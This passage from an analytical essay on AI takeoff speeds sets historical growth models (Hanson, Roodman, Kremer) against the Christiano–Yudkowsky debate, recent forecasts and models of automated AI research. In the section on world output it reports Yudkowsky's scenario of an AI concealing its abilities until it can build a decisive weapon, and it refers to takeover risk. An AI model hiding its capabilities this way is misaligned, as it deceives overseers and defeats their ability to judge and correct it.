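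When the new sector can fully replace the old one, the takeoff is fast only if the sector doubles in less than about seven months. If it doubles every seven to twelve months, the takeoff is slow. If it takes a year or longer to double and doesn't speed up, total output never doubles within a year, so there is no takeoff of either kind.

The same calculation works for other substitution powers.

| Substitution power a | The takeoff is fast if the new mode doubles more often than every |
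|---|---|
| 2.4 (Hanson's farming step) | 10.5 months |
| 1 (plain sum) | 7 months |
| 0.094 (Hanson's industrial step) | 1 month |

A gradual step therefore makes a slow takeoff much more likely, but Hanson's projected mode is too fast to produce one at any of the three values. If a mode with a 2.3-week doubling time arrived as gradually as industry did, output would grow by about 38% in the four years before its first one-year doubling began.

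Christiano accepts that AI could speed up growth through a small, fast-growing sector. In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he describes an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. By the time it reaches 10% of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later it adds about 10. He still thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely, given those doubling times and how much the automated and human parts of the economy would depend on each other.

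The arithmetic supports him if the doubling times are right. Total output completes a four-year doubling by the time the automated sector reaches 47% of the economy if the sector doubles every year, or about 61% if it doubles every two years. If the sector sped up only after that, the takeoff would still count as slow. The disagreement with Hanson is therefore mainly about whether the new mode would double in a year or in two weeks, and either is compatible with a step.

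### Steps that run out

The step reading doesn't have to rely on Hanson's formula. In a looser version, the economy sometimes enters a much faster phase, and each phase ends after some number of doublings, when its opportunities begin to run out. AI could then bring very fast growth for a while without putting the economy on a path towards infinity. This version doesn't predict how sharp the transition would be or whether another would follow.

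The geography of the Industrial Revolution gives this view some support. Industry began in Britain and the Netherlands and spread slowly. If population drove growth as simply as Kremer's model suggests, we might expect industry to have begun in China or India instead. The actual pattern is easier to explain if industry was a new way of organizing production that started in one place, although Kremer's model could also allow for local luck and institutions.

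British growth rates fit a sequence of growth modes less neatly. By one set of estimates, the British economy grew by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781 and by about 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. At 0.6%, output doubles in about 115 years, compared with 909 years in Hanson's farming mode. Either Britain had begun to leave the farming mode centuries before it had many factories, or growth was accelerating all along. When the start of a new mode is this hard to date, an abrupt step is difficult to distinguish from a smooth curve.

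If steps do end after a certain number of doublings, we can make a crude estimate of when the next one might come. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, and industry has had about 10 so far. Suppose every doubling carries the same chance of ending the phase, and we begin with no particular view about how large that chance is. The probability that the industrial phase lasts at least k more doublings is then

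(26.5 / (26.5 + k))^2

where 26.5 is the total number of doublings observed. At the recent pace of one doubling every 20 years, a century contains five, and the chance of a new phase starting within it is about 29%. The median wait is 11 doublings, or roughly 220 years. These figures use no information about AI, and they come from two completed phases, so they mostly show that another step this century would not be very surprising. They don't help much with choosing a date.

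They also leave open whether "phases" are a natural category. Farming and industry may be two large changes with different causes, in which case we can't infer anything about the next change from the number of doublings between them.

### Steps that keep coming

Roodman points out that Hanson's reasoning, if extended to a cascade of further revolutions, would also produce a singularity. Suppose each new mode is 150 times faster than the last and runs for eight doublings. A mode that doubles every two weeks would last 16 weeks. The next would double every 2.2 hours and last 18 hours, and the one after that would last about seven minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than 17 weeks. Growth would be exponential within each mode, but output would still become infinite on a definite date.

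Hanson thinks it quite unreasonable to expect an endless series of faster growth modes, and asks only whether a world that has seen several might see one more. He expects growth to reach physical limits soon afterwards. Even a mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years would double the economy 20 times in 40 years, more doublings than in any previous mode.

We can also compare the two readings by the feedback exponent B that each implies. In Hanson's preferred fit, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled 7.6 times during the farming era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. Dividing the growth-rate doublings by the output doublings gives an average B of 0.89 for the step to farming and 0.95 for the step to industry. Over a long enough timescale, Hanson's steps therefore follow a hyperbola with B of about 0.9. This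 is steeper than Roodman's estimate of 0.55, partly because Hanson's industrial mode is faster than any growth the world economy has yet sustained.

*A note on historical economic growth* argues that if better data showed that history was a series of growth modes, extrapolating it would still give a good chance of dramatic acceleration this century, although the economy might reach its limits somewhat later. The case for acceleration would be weaker than under a single curve, because there is no strong reason for successive modes to follow a regular pattern.

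A smooth acceleration could also end in a new growth mode. Ord thinks it is particularly likely that each round of AI helping to build better AI will take some minimum amount of time. The growth rate of AI capability would then rise continuously as people became less involved, and settle at a much higher, roughly constant level. On a graph covering several centuries, the rise would look like a step.

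## How the takeoff debate uses the historical curve

To predict from the history of world output how abrupt an AI transition would be, we need three premises:

- Past growth accelerated continuously rather than in a few jumps.
- Progress in AI will follow the same kind of process.
- World output will reflect the changes that matter.

Christiano comes closest to defending all three. In his 2018 essay, he treats continuous, hyperbolic acceleration as the default and finds the arguments for a sudden takeoff too weak to overturn that default. Garfinkel doubts that past growth accelerated continuously. Yudkowsky thinks that we could learn little about a new kind of mind from even a perfectly smooth history, and that world output might look ordinary until very late.

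### The evidence for continuous acceleration

In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano supposes that world population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. Kremer's figures imply slower growth after the year 1, but even at that slower rate, population would have grown more than 1,000-fold in the 10,000 years before. In the same figures, it grew only about 40-fold, which suggests that growth sped up. However, most of this acceleration disappears if the population in the year 1 was 50% larger than estimated. Christiano accepts that the error could easily be that large, and that the farming era therefore provides little evidence either way.

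Garfinkel also estimated the feedback exponent B directly from population figures up to 1700, and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both steady growth (B = 0) and quite strong acceleration, but not Kremer's value of 1. Roodman replied that whether B equals 1 matters less than whether it is above zero, since any positive value leads to a singularity.

Garfinkel's case for a step rests more on how the eras differed than on growth rates. Farmers could accumulate more capital than nomadic foragers, and they also gained from clearing land and spreading better crops. Industrial economies added fossil fuels, mass education, modern finance and organized research. Modern countries also grow at very different rates for reasons that have little to do with their size, and growth can surge once an obstacle such as bad political institutions disappears. Premodern societies may have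 faced many such obstacles.

Christiano replies that a long list of differences makes a jump less likely, unless something caused them all to change together. If seven factors change at different times, their combined effect is gradual. Garfinkel thinks the factors may have triggered one another. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, in which trade raised wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal provided the energy to run them.

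However, growth had already sped up between 1500 and 1800, before coal mattered much. Garfinkel attributes part of this to a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. Christiano is less interested in the cause. He argues that if growth accelerated a great deal before the supposed tipping point, a forecaster would have wanted to predict that acceleration.

Garfinkel concludes that the step reading is "at least comparably plausible", but says he doesn't hold this view very firmly. He thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is messy growth within each era, below a rough ceiling that rose from one era to the next. He considers this more likely than Hanson's steady exponentials. The poor data make it hard to justify much more confidence in either reading.

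### Whether small S-curves add up to smooth growth

In another exchange in the same comments, one commenter argued that most industries follow an S-curve, with a burst of fast growth followed by a plateau and often a decline. Many small S-curves can add up to one large S-curve, so they need not produce smooth growth in the whole economy.

Christiano disagreed about the facts. He thought productivity in semiconductors, batteries, farming and manufacturing had improved fairly continuously for decades, as people learned from each other and refined the technology they inherited. He accepted that adoption of a technology often follows an S-curve, because it can't exceed 100%, but thought productivity was the better comparison for economic growth. A third participant cited studies in which the prices of some technologies fell exponentially for more than 30 years. The first commenter thought many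 of the same graphs looked S-shaped, and that falling input prices could hide a plateau in an industry's own methods. Neither side ran the regressions that might have settled this.

Even perfect data on individual industries wouldn't be enough to tell whether total growth is smooth, because that also depends on how unequal the S-curves are. If a hundred of them contribute similar amounts, the total is fairly smooth, since each adds only about 1%. But if the probability of a gain larger than x falls more slowly than 1/x, the largest gain remains a sizeable share of the total however many there are. The commenter suspected that innovation is closer to this second case, with a few S-curves explaining most of the change.

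A smooth total is hyperbolic only if new S-curves arrive faster, or bring larger proportional gains, as the economy grows. Christiano's examples are good evidence that technology often improves gradually, but they don't show that the rate of improvement rises.

### Why the choice may matter less than it seems

Christiano's own conclusion from history is only "maybe, maybe not". He thinks acceleration happens somewhat randomly, on a timescale that depends on the current growth rate, so each doubling of output brings a significant chance of it. He thinks this holds whether the past was one noisy curve or a series of revolutions. Decades of slower growth make stagnation more likely than this simple rule implies, but he still thinks further acceleration is the best single guess.

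Christiano thinks the historical record mainly weakens the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. It also leads him to dismiss the argument that this century can't be unusually important because most centuries aren't. Beyond that, he thinks we have to look at the technology itself.

*A note on historical economic growth* reaches a similar view by separating the historical evidence from the theory. Most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods. If past growth turned out to show very little continuous acceleration, this theoretical argument would lose some support but still stand.

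Roodman also told Garfinkel that growth may be best seen as episodic, and that the episodes could all be over. But he pointed out that even a small weight on an explosive model greatly raises the probability of extreme outcomes. Someone who gives 90% probability to steady growth and 10% to Roodman's hyperbola should assign close to a 10% chance to explosive growth.

Which reading is right doesn't matter very much for whether growth will accelerate at all. It matters more for how abrupt the change would be, since Hanson's steps can be far faster than a hyperbola with B equal to 0.55, but historical data is least useful for judging abruptness.

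### Christiano's case for gradual AI progress

Christiano expects useful, weaker versions of a technology to come before stronger ones. For example, he expects a less powerful AI to raise growth to about 50% a year before any AI can double world output in a year, and he thinks the gap would be years rather than months. On a hyperbola, annual growth takes a little under two years to rise from 50% to 100% if B is 0.55, and about one year if B is 1. The historical curve therefore only just supports him.

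Christiano expects useful precursors for an economic reason. If a company could spend some amount on an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would probably have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform it. When many well-funded groups compete, they also find the easy improvements early. He accepts that a single project can leap ahead when a large laboratory enters a field of individual programmers, which is how he explains the sudden progress of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He doesn't expect this in an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending jumped from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

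He also gives two simple ways to get hyperbolic growth:

- A civilization with spare energy can reinvest its output and grow exponentially, even if its technology never improves. If expansion also improves technology, the growth rate rises with size.
- Technology can improve without any physical expansion. If better technology helps enough with further research, progress again speeds up.

In both cases, B depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The argument makes hyperbolic growth plausible for AI without relying on ancient population estimates, but it doesn't determine how large B would be.

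In 2021 Christiano roughly estimated that the efficiency of AI systems would double about once a year while only humans did the research, and every six months by the time AI did most of the work. After that, he expected roughly hyperbolic growth. If each doubling then took half as long as the one before, the whole sequence, including the six-month doubling, would fit into one year.

### Yudkowsky's reply about a new kind of mind

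Yudkowsky thinks this argument fails because usefulness need not rise in step with technology. His main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the relevant brain "technology", he argues, but far less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world. A small change in design seems to have produced many abilities at once.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* applies the pace of human evolution to AI. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the time since AI research began in 1955 is about one year, which is how long AI would take to go from chimpanzee to human level. An AI at chimpanzee level probably couldn't double world output, so there would be no slow takeoff.

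Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at technology, so a simple, enormously useful change could go undiscovered for a long time. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, while the systems are still weak in other ways. This is a good reason not to use the evolutionary timescale for AI. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that such changes exist, and that researchers may not find them in a convenient order.

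He also doubts that heavy spending rules out surprises. The Wright brothers accounted for very little of the money spent on transport, and the first nuclear reactor for very little of the money spent on military research. A trillion dollars could go into AI while hardly anyone invested in the approach that turned out to matter. Christiano's argument therefore requires both large total spending and early investment in the right approaches.

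Yudkowsky also uses computer chips to argue against extending past trends. The number of transistors on a chip once doubled about every 18 months, but that pace depended on how fast human engineers could think. If minds that ran a million times faster did the same work, and nothing else held them up, the doubling would take 47 seconds. In practice something else would hold them up, such as building factories or running experiments. The objection is strong against extending a steady exponential but weaker against extending a hyperbola, which already includes the idea that more or better researchers make progress faster.

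### A steep hyperbola and a discontinuity

In an online discussion of Christiano's slow takeoff view, one commenter asked him whether a hyperbola that suddenly shoots upwards is much different from a discontinuity. The commenter thought change might become abrupt once AI could pursue goals in general, learn whatever it needed and design better AI. Christiano asked why any of these abilities should arrive all at once, since systems could gradually learn faster and learn more complex things.

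But he also said he expected months rather than years between AI that was better than humans at everything and a "singularity". He didn't think this interval mattered much, because by then people would either have solved the problem of controlling AI or be dead. Another participant suggested that the real dispute was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, would follow earlier systems that were almost as good in every way that mattered strategically. The first commenter came to agree that the sharpness of the curve was not the main disagreement.

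In the 2021 debate, Christiano argued that if an AI could improve itself enough to end the world in a day, one that could do so in a month would have existed years earlier and acted first. On a hyperbola, weaker systems always come first, although the time to study them shrinks. For example, if a six-month doubling is followed by a three-month one, then by the end a system half as effective has existed for three months and one a quarter as effective for nine. After a true discontinuity, there would be no such systems to learn from.

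Yudkowsky accepts that some quantity usually changes continuously, but thinks it may not be the one that matters. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom can cause others to split. If each causes 0.999 more on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds, whereas if each causes 1.001 more, it grows about 22,000-fold. He says there was a reactor just short of a self-sustaining reaction before the first one that worked, but only an hour before.

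This shows how a tiny change in a design can have a huge effect, which a curve fitted to past output wouldn't capture. Christiano says his own models include a similar threshold, where exponential growth becomes hyperbolic, but he disagrees about how fast growth would be just after it. With a doubling time of six months at that point, the threshold would still matter a great deal, but people would have months rather than hours to notice it.

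Another commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky might expect B to rise as innovations made further innovations easier to combine. Growth would then look like an ordinary hyperbola for a long time before becoming much steeper. Neither reading of economic history rules this out, since both depend on the future repeating some regularity from the past.

### Whether world output shows what matters

In 2021 Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He expected growth to stay ordinary partly because factors other than technology often limit output. Researchers could design a vaccine in a day, but approval took much longer. AI might be able to drive cars or build houses years before governments allowed it to on a large scale.

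An AI might also hide its abilities, in which case its real progress would not appear in economic statistics until too late. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best strategy is to seem less capable than it is for the year it takes to reach that level.

Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would block AI from making factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips. But if only a few places allowed it, world output might not change quickly. If a country with 2% of world output doubled its economy in a year, it would add only two percentage points to world growth.

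Christiano also said he could be wrong about output even if he was right about the technology. If investment in AI research never rose above 1% of the economy, AI companies could still be that small a share of the economy when takeoff began. And if people were unable or unwilling to use AI for AI research, then suddenly changed their minds, he thought a very fast takeoff was likely.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one sign that would favor Christiano's view. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth would sound much more like Christiano's story than his own if it clearly came from widespread AI and not from a recovery after a pandemic. The absence of such growth would be weaker evidence, because in Yudkowsky's story growth stays ordinary right up to the end.

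*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people could lose the ability to change the outcome before output accelerates. It places the first visible signs of a past economic explosion at about 1700, and the point of no return earlier. If that is right, anyone who waited for clear evidence in the output figures would have been too late, even if the curve was smooth.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a measure closer to the technology: how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work. This measure would miss an AI that concealed its abilities, but it could reveal rapid change well before new products had spread through the economy.

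### Current forecasts

In early 2022 Christiano, the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, still gave about a one-third chance to a fast one. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him for his current view. Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than humans at almost everything. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

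Christiano's reason is that AI is automating more and more of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described ten years earlier. Christiano also said there was "very little chance" of a transition that "looks smooth", but he was talking about how well society would cope, so this doesn't contradict his belief in continuous progress.

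The forecast is harder to reconcile with the four-year test's definition of a slow takeoff. A four-year doubling that ended in November 2027 would have begun in late 2023. If output grew by 3% in each of the first three years, it would have to grow by more than 80% in the fourth. Superintelligence within a year could therefore lead to a slow takeoff only if its economic effects took several more years to arrive.

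Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who modeled AI development as hyperbolic growth in *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022), is less convinced that the change is so close. In a 27 November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said he disagreed with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power, perhaps achieving ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

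Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which seems to be a large change from his earlier views. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, and a 2025 interview with Patel opened with the claim that AGI was three decades away. The size of the change is uncertain because the forecasts don't all refer to the same event.

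Erdil, Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree mainly about how far better software can speed up AI research before a shortage of computing power or data stops it. World output plays little part in their disagreement. Roodman (2026), by contrast, bases its estimate on the historical curve and still gives 2047 as the median year for an explosion in world output.

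## The slowdown since the 1960s and how acceleration could resume

A hyperbola fitted to the past can describe an AI transition only if growth starts accelerating again. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, but by only about 3.6% a year between 2000 and 2019. If growth had followed a single hyperbola, it would have been faster in the later period, because the economy was much larger.

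The slowdown has repeatedly pushed back the date Roodman's model gives for the singularity. *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* (TAI is transformative AI) lists the dates the model gives when its data stops at different years.

| Last year of data | Predicted singularity | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2045 | – |
| 1960 | 2020 | 25 years earlier |
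| 1970 | 2010 | 10 years earlier |
| 1980 | 2014 | 4 years later |
| 1990 | 2022 | 8 years later |
| 2000 | 2031 | 9 years later |
| 2010 | 2038 | 7 years later |
| 2019 | 2047 | 9 years later |

The postwar boom made the projected date when the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity 35 years earlier, but data since 1970 have made it 37 years later, moving it from 2010 to 2047. That date was 40 years away in 1970 and still 28 years away in 2019, so the wait shortened by only 12 years over a 49-year period.

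If growth has stopped accelerating, we should expect the projected singularity date to retreat. The time left on a hyperbola is 1 / (B × growth rate), so for an economy growing at a constant 3.6%, with B equal to 0.55, this formula always puts the singularity about 50 years away. Roodman's date retreats more slowly because his model also uses the level of output.

The same post suggests moving the median date significantly later and widening the range around it, because growth has been slower than the model predicts but could enter a faster period at any time. The wider range seems clearly right, because growth has mostly fallen short of the model for so long.

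### When population left the curve

Population shows a similar break. When B is 1, the inverse of population (1/population) falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity, so a departure from the hyperbola appears as a bend. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 fits the data from about 1700 to 2000. After 2000, the line bends away from zero. The paper's adjusted curve instead peaks in 2030, at 8.23 billion people, and then declines.

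The break probably came before 2000. Yakovenko's unadjusted formula gives a population of about 8.5 billion in 2000, growing at 3.4% a year, but the actual figures were about 6.1 billion and 1.3%. This gap looks small on a graph of inverse population because all large populations lie close to zero there. In the mid-1970s, growth fell below the rate the formula requires, as it did with von Foerster's formula. The predicted peak is also too low, since the population has already reached about 8.3 billion.

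Yakovenko's findings about earlier centuries are harder to reconcile with a single curve. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. Growth then slowly began to accelerate, and around 1693 it switched to a much faster curve. Growth rises with population on both curves, but at the same population it is about four times as fast on the later one. In the hyperbolic formula, this is roughly a jump in the constant s with little change in B. Yakovenko attributes the switch to industry and fossil fuels. The ancient figures are as poor here as in every other fit, but the result illustrates how an accelerating process can contain an abrupt step.

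### Why the acceleration stopped

The usual explanation is that richer people had fewer children. Extra output then no longer led to more people, and therefore to the extra researchers who make growth accelerate in Kremer's mechanism. Growth could still continue, because countries educated more of their people and employed a larger share of them in research.

Slower population growth explains the slowdown of the 1970s less well than it explains why growth didn't start accelerating again later. Population growth peaked in 1968 and output growth slowed after 1973, but a fall in births takes at least two decades to reduce the supply of researchers. The initial slowdown probably had more to do with the end of the postwar recovery in Europe and Japan.

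### Two ways to restart the curve

Growth could begin to accelerate from its present rate, or it could first jump to the rate the old curve implies. With B equal to 0.55 and 28 years left, that rate is 6.5% a year for 2019, nearly twice the average for 2000 to 2019. The gap has probably widened since then. If output has grown by 3% a year since 2019, the economy is now about 23% larger, and the old curve implies 7.3% growth at that size. The table compares the two possibilities, with B equal to 0.55 in both.

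| | Acceleration from 3% | Jump to 7.3%, then acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Years until growth reaches 10% | 42 | 7 |
| Years until growth reaches 30% | 55 | 19 |
| Years until the singularity | 61 | 25 |

Both paths count as slow under the four-year test, and their final years are identical. But growth exceeds 30% about 36 years sooner on the path with a jump. The jump itself would also be abrupt, since the growth rate would more than double at once.

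Forecasts that extend Roodman's curve to 2047 therefore include a sudden catch-up that is easy to overlook. The catch-up makes sense if the old relationship between output and growth still holds but something has been blocking it. If the obstacle is a shortage of researchers, AI could remove it very quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, which implies a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading AI companies now employ. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no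 more to run than today's.

Still, we have no good reason to expect growth to land exactly on the old curve. For most of history, the constant s depended on how quickly extra food led to extra people. With automated research, it would depend on how quickly money and computer chips could be turned into useful ideas, which could be much faster or, in some industries, slower. The old curve makes a jump easier to imagine, but we can't use it to predict how large the jump would be.

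### How automated research could raise B above zero

Most models of this process use an equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns ratio r is λ / β.

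When humans do the research, E depends on the number of researchers. If that number grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of software quality settles at r × n, where the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty. With r equal to 1.4 and 5% more researchers every year, quality grows by 7% a year and does not accelerate. This is also how an economy can keep growing steadily after population stops depending on output.

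Full automation makes E depend on A. If better software halves the computing power that an automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). In the notation used for world output,

B = λ − β = β × (r − 1)

So B is above zero whenever r is above 1. Because B here describes how software feeds back into its own growth, we can't compare it directly with Roodman's 0.55 for world output.

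Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate r for three areas of AI research. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39 and B is 0.39. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1.

The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters when β is fixed at 1.01 and software quality initially doubles in 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use.

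| Returns ratio r | B | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | −0.27 | 121% | never | – |
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 95% | 7 years | 47 |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 76% | 17 months | 8.5 |
| 2.09 | 1.10 | 47% | 8 months | 3 |

At the central value of r, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks by the end of the 17 months, and software would have to improve about 370-fold in that time. If r were 1.07, software would have to double 47 times to reach the same pace, an improvement of more than 100 trillion-fold, and physical limits would almost certainly stop progress first. An r only slightly above 1 would therefore be hard to distinguish from no acceleration.

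The estimates could be biased in either direction. They come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. That would make r too high for a future in which automated researchers multiply faster than chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, so their result depends on where they drew each area's boundaries.

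λ may also not stay constant. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that it is implausible that every doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. This weakens the extrapolation from thousands of people to millions of AI systems, though Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable.

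B could become positive before AI has automated all research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that would continue even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They roughly estimate that each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for such an acceleration to begin. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point, though it seems to be rising.

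### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Better software is only one possible feedback loop. AI could also help design better chips, and higher output could pay for more chips and more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in each sector can raise productivity in others. They call growth explosive when it is superexponential, whether or not it exceeds 30% a year. For this to happen, the technological and economic loops together must be strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In money terms, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

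Whether the economy meets this condition depends on workers' share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson and his coauthors report that the threshold is only 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward the threshold as automating one in final goods production.

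AI would have to automate 8% of tasks to double the economy's long-run growth rate from 3% to 6%. Automating only 5 percentage points more, or 13% of tasks in total, would make growth superexponential, with no finite long-run rate.

A simpler feedback loop shows why the effect is so uneven. Suppose each extra unit of growth causes a further fraction f of a unit, and so on. Total growth is then 1 / (1 − f) times the original growth. It is twice the original when f is 0.5 and ten times the original when f is 0.9, but has no finite value when f reaches 1. A small increase in f therefore adds far more growth when f is already close to 1.

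This also makes it harder to tell whether growth has returned to the old curve. An economy with 8% of its tasks automated would eventually grow at about 6% a year, close to the 6.5% that Roodman's curve implies for 2019. But its growth would then stay at about 6% instead of continuing to rise, so reaching the old curve's rate would not show that the economy had returned to the curve.

The 13% figure is surprisingly low partly because the simple version of the model assumes that enough growth in what AI produces can always make up for slow growth in tasks that only humans can do. If those tasks instead become bottlenecks, each additional AI worker contributes less and growth tails off. Davidson and his coauthors consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still become superexponential if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the pace of automation matters as well as its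 extent.

In one simple simulation that leaves out the bottlenecks, automating all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. But just above the threshold, the singularity may be many decades away.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organization Forethought, gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The figures are 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The piece relies on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the four economists behind the 2026 model, so it isn't independent support for that model. It also explains why software could accelerate first despite being the least certain loop. Companies can copy better software immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

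### Whether crossing the threshold would look smooth

The change is gradual as B passes zero. On a hyperbola, the doubling time is 0.693 × B × T, where T is the time left, so it shortens by 0.693 × B years every year. Doubling times slowly lengthen when B is slightly below zero and slowly shorten when it is slightly above.

Suppose the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and B for software rises steadily from zero to 0.39 over two years. If we ignore any direct boost from the automation itself, the doubling time changes as follows.

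| Months since B passed zero | B | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 4.3 months |
| 12 | 0.20 | 3.7 months |
| 18 | 0.29 | 2.7 months |
| 24 | 0.39 | 1.3 months |

In the first six months, the change is too small to notice in most data. After two years, software is improving more than three times as fast as at the start, and if B then stays at 0.39, the singularity is less than five months away. The curve has no break, but on a graph covering a century it would look like a new regime.

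How abrupt the change is depends on how far and how quickly B rises, and the pace of automation largely determines both. That pace may be fast. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development under only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. This share doesn't measure B, since AI could do much routine work without finding many new ideas. But its rise makes a crossing that takes decades seem unlikely, at least for software.

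World output would accelerate more gradually than software because it starts from a much lower growth rate. At 3% growth, output doubles every 23 years. If B for output also became 0.39, the doubling time would shorten by only about three months a year, and the singularity would be 85 years away. The world economy would still be growing at less than 4% after two decades, whereas software would be transformed within 17 months with the same exponent. For output to change abruptly, its growth rate would first have to jump, or B would have to be far higher than any of Roodman's estimates for output.

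Automating production could cause such a jump. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to make more machines would dramatically raise growth even if AI did no research. They find that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it on its own. If technology stayed the same, these machines would multiply at a roughly constant rate, so the economy would move into a faster growth mode of the kind Hanson describes. Research by AI could then make the growth rate keep rising.

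## How delays in the feedback loop change the curve

A hyperbola leaves out the delays that Roodman mentions, because its growth rate at any moment depends on the level at that same moment. In Kremer's mechanism, a new idea first has to increase the food supply, and the extra children this food supports have to grow up before they can invent anything. An AI company has to train a new model and deploy it before the model can help build the next one.

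Leaving out these delays makes little difference while growth is slow, as when output doubled every thousand years and an idea took 25 years to produce results. But on a hyperbola with B equal to 1 and a first doubling of 100 years, the seventh doubling takes 19 months and the twentieth takes 100 minutes. A human population can't double in 19 months, so the equation must fail well before the singularity. For AI, when it fails depends on how quickly companies can complete a round of improvement.

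### Accelerating forever without a singularity

Ord starts with growth that has no delay. Let A be a measure of AI capability, and suppose it rises by f(A) a year when its level is A. A small gain dA then takes dA / f(A) years, and the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero as A rises, the curve has a singularity after t* years. If f(A) reaches zero, growth stops. When f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so the singularity comes after one year. When f(A) is A, growth is exponential and the integral is infinite.

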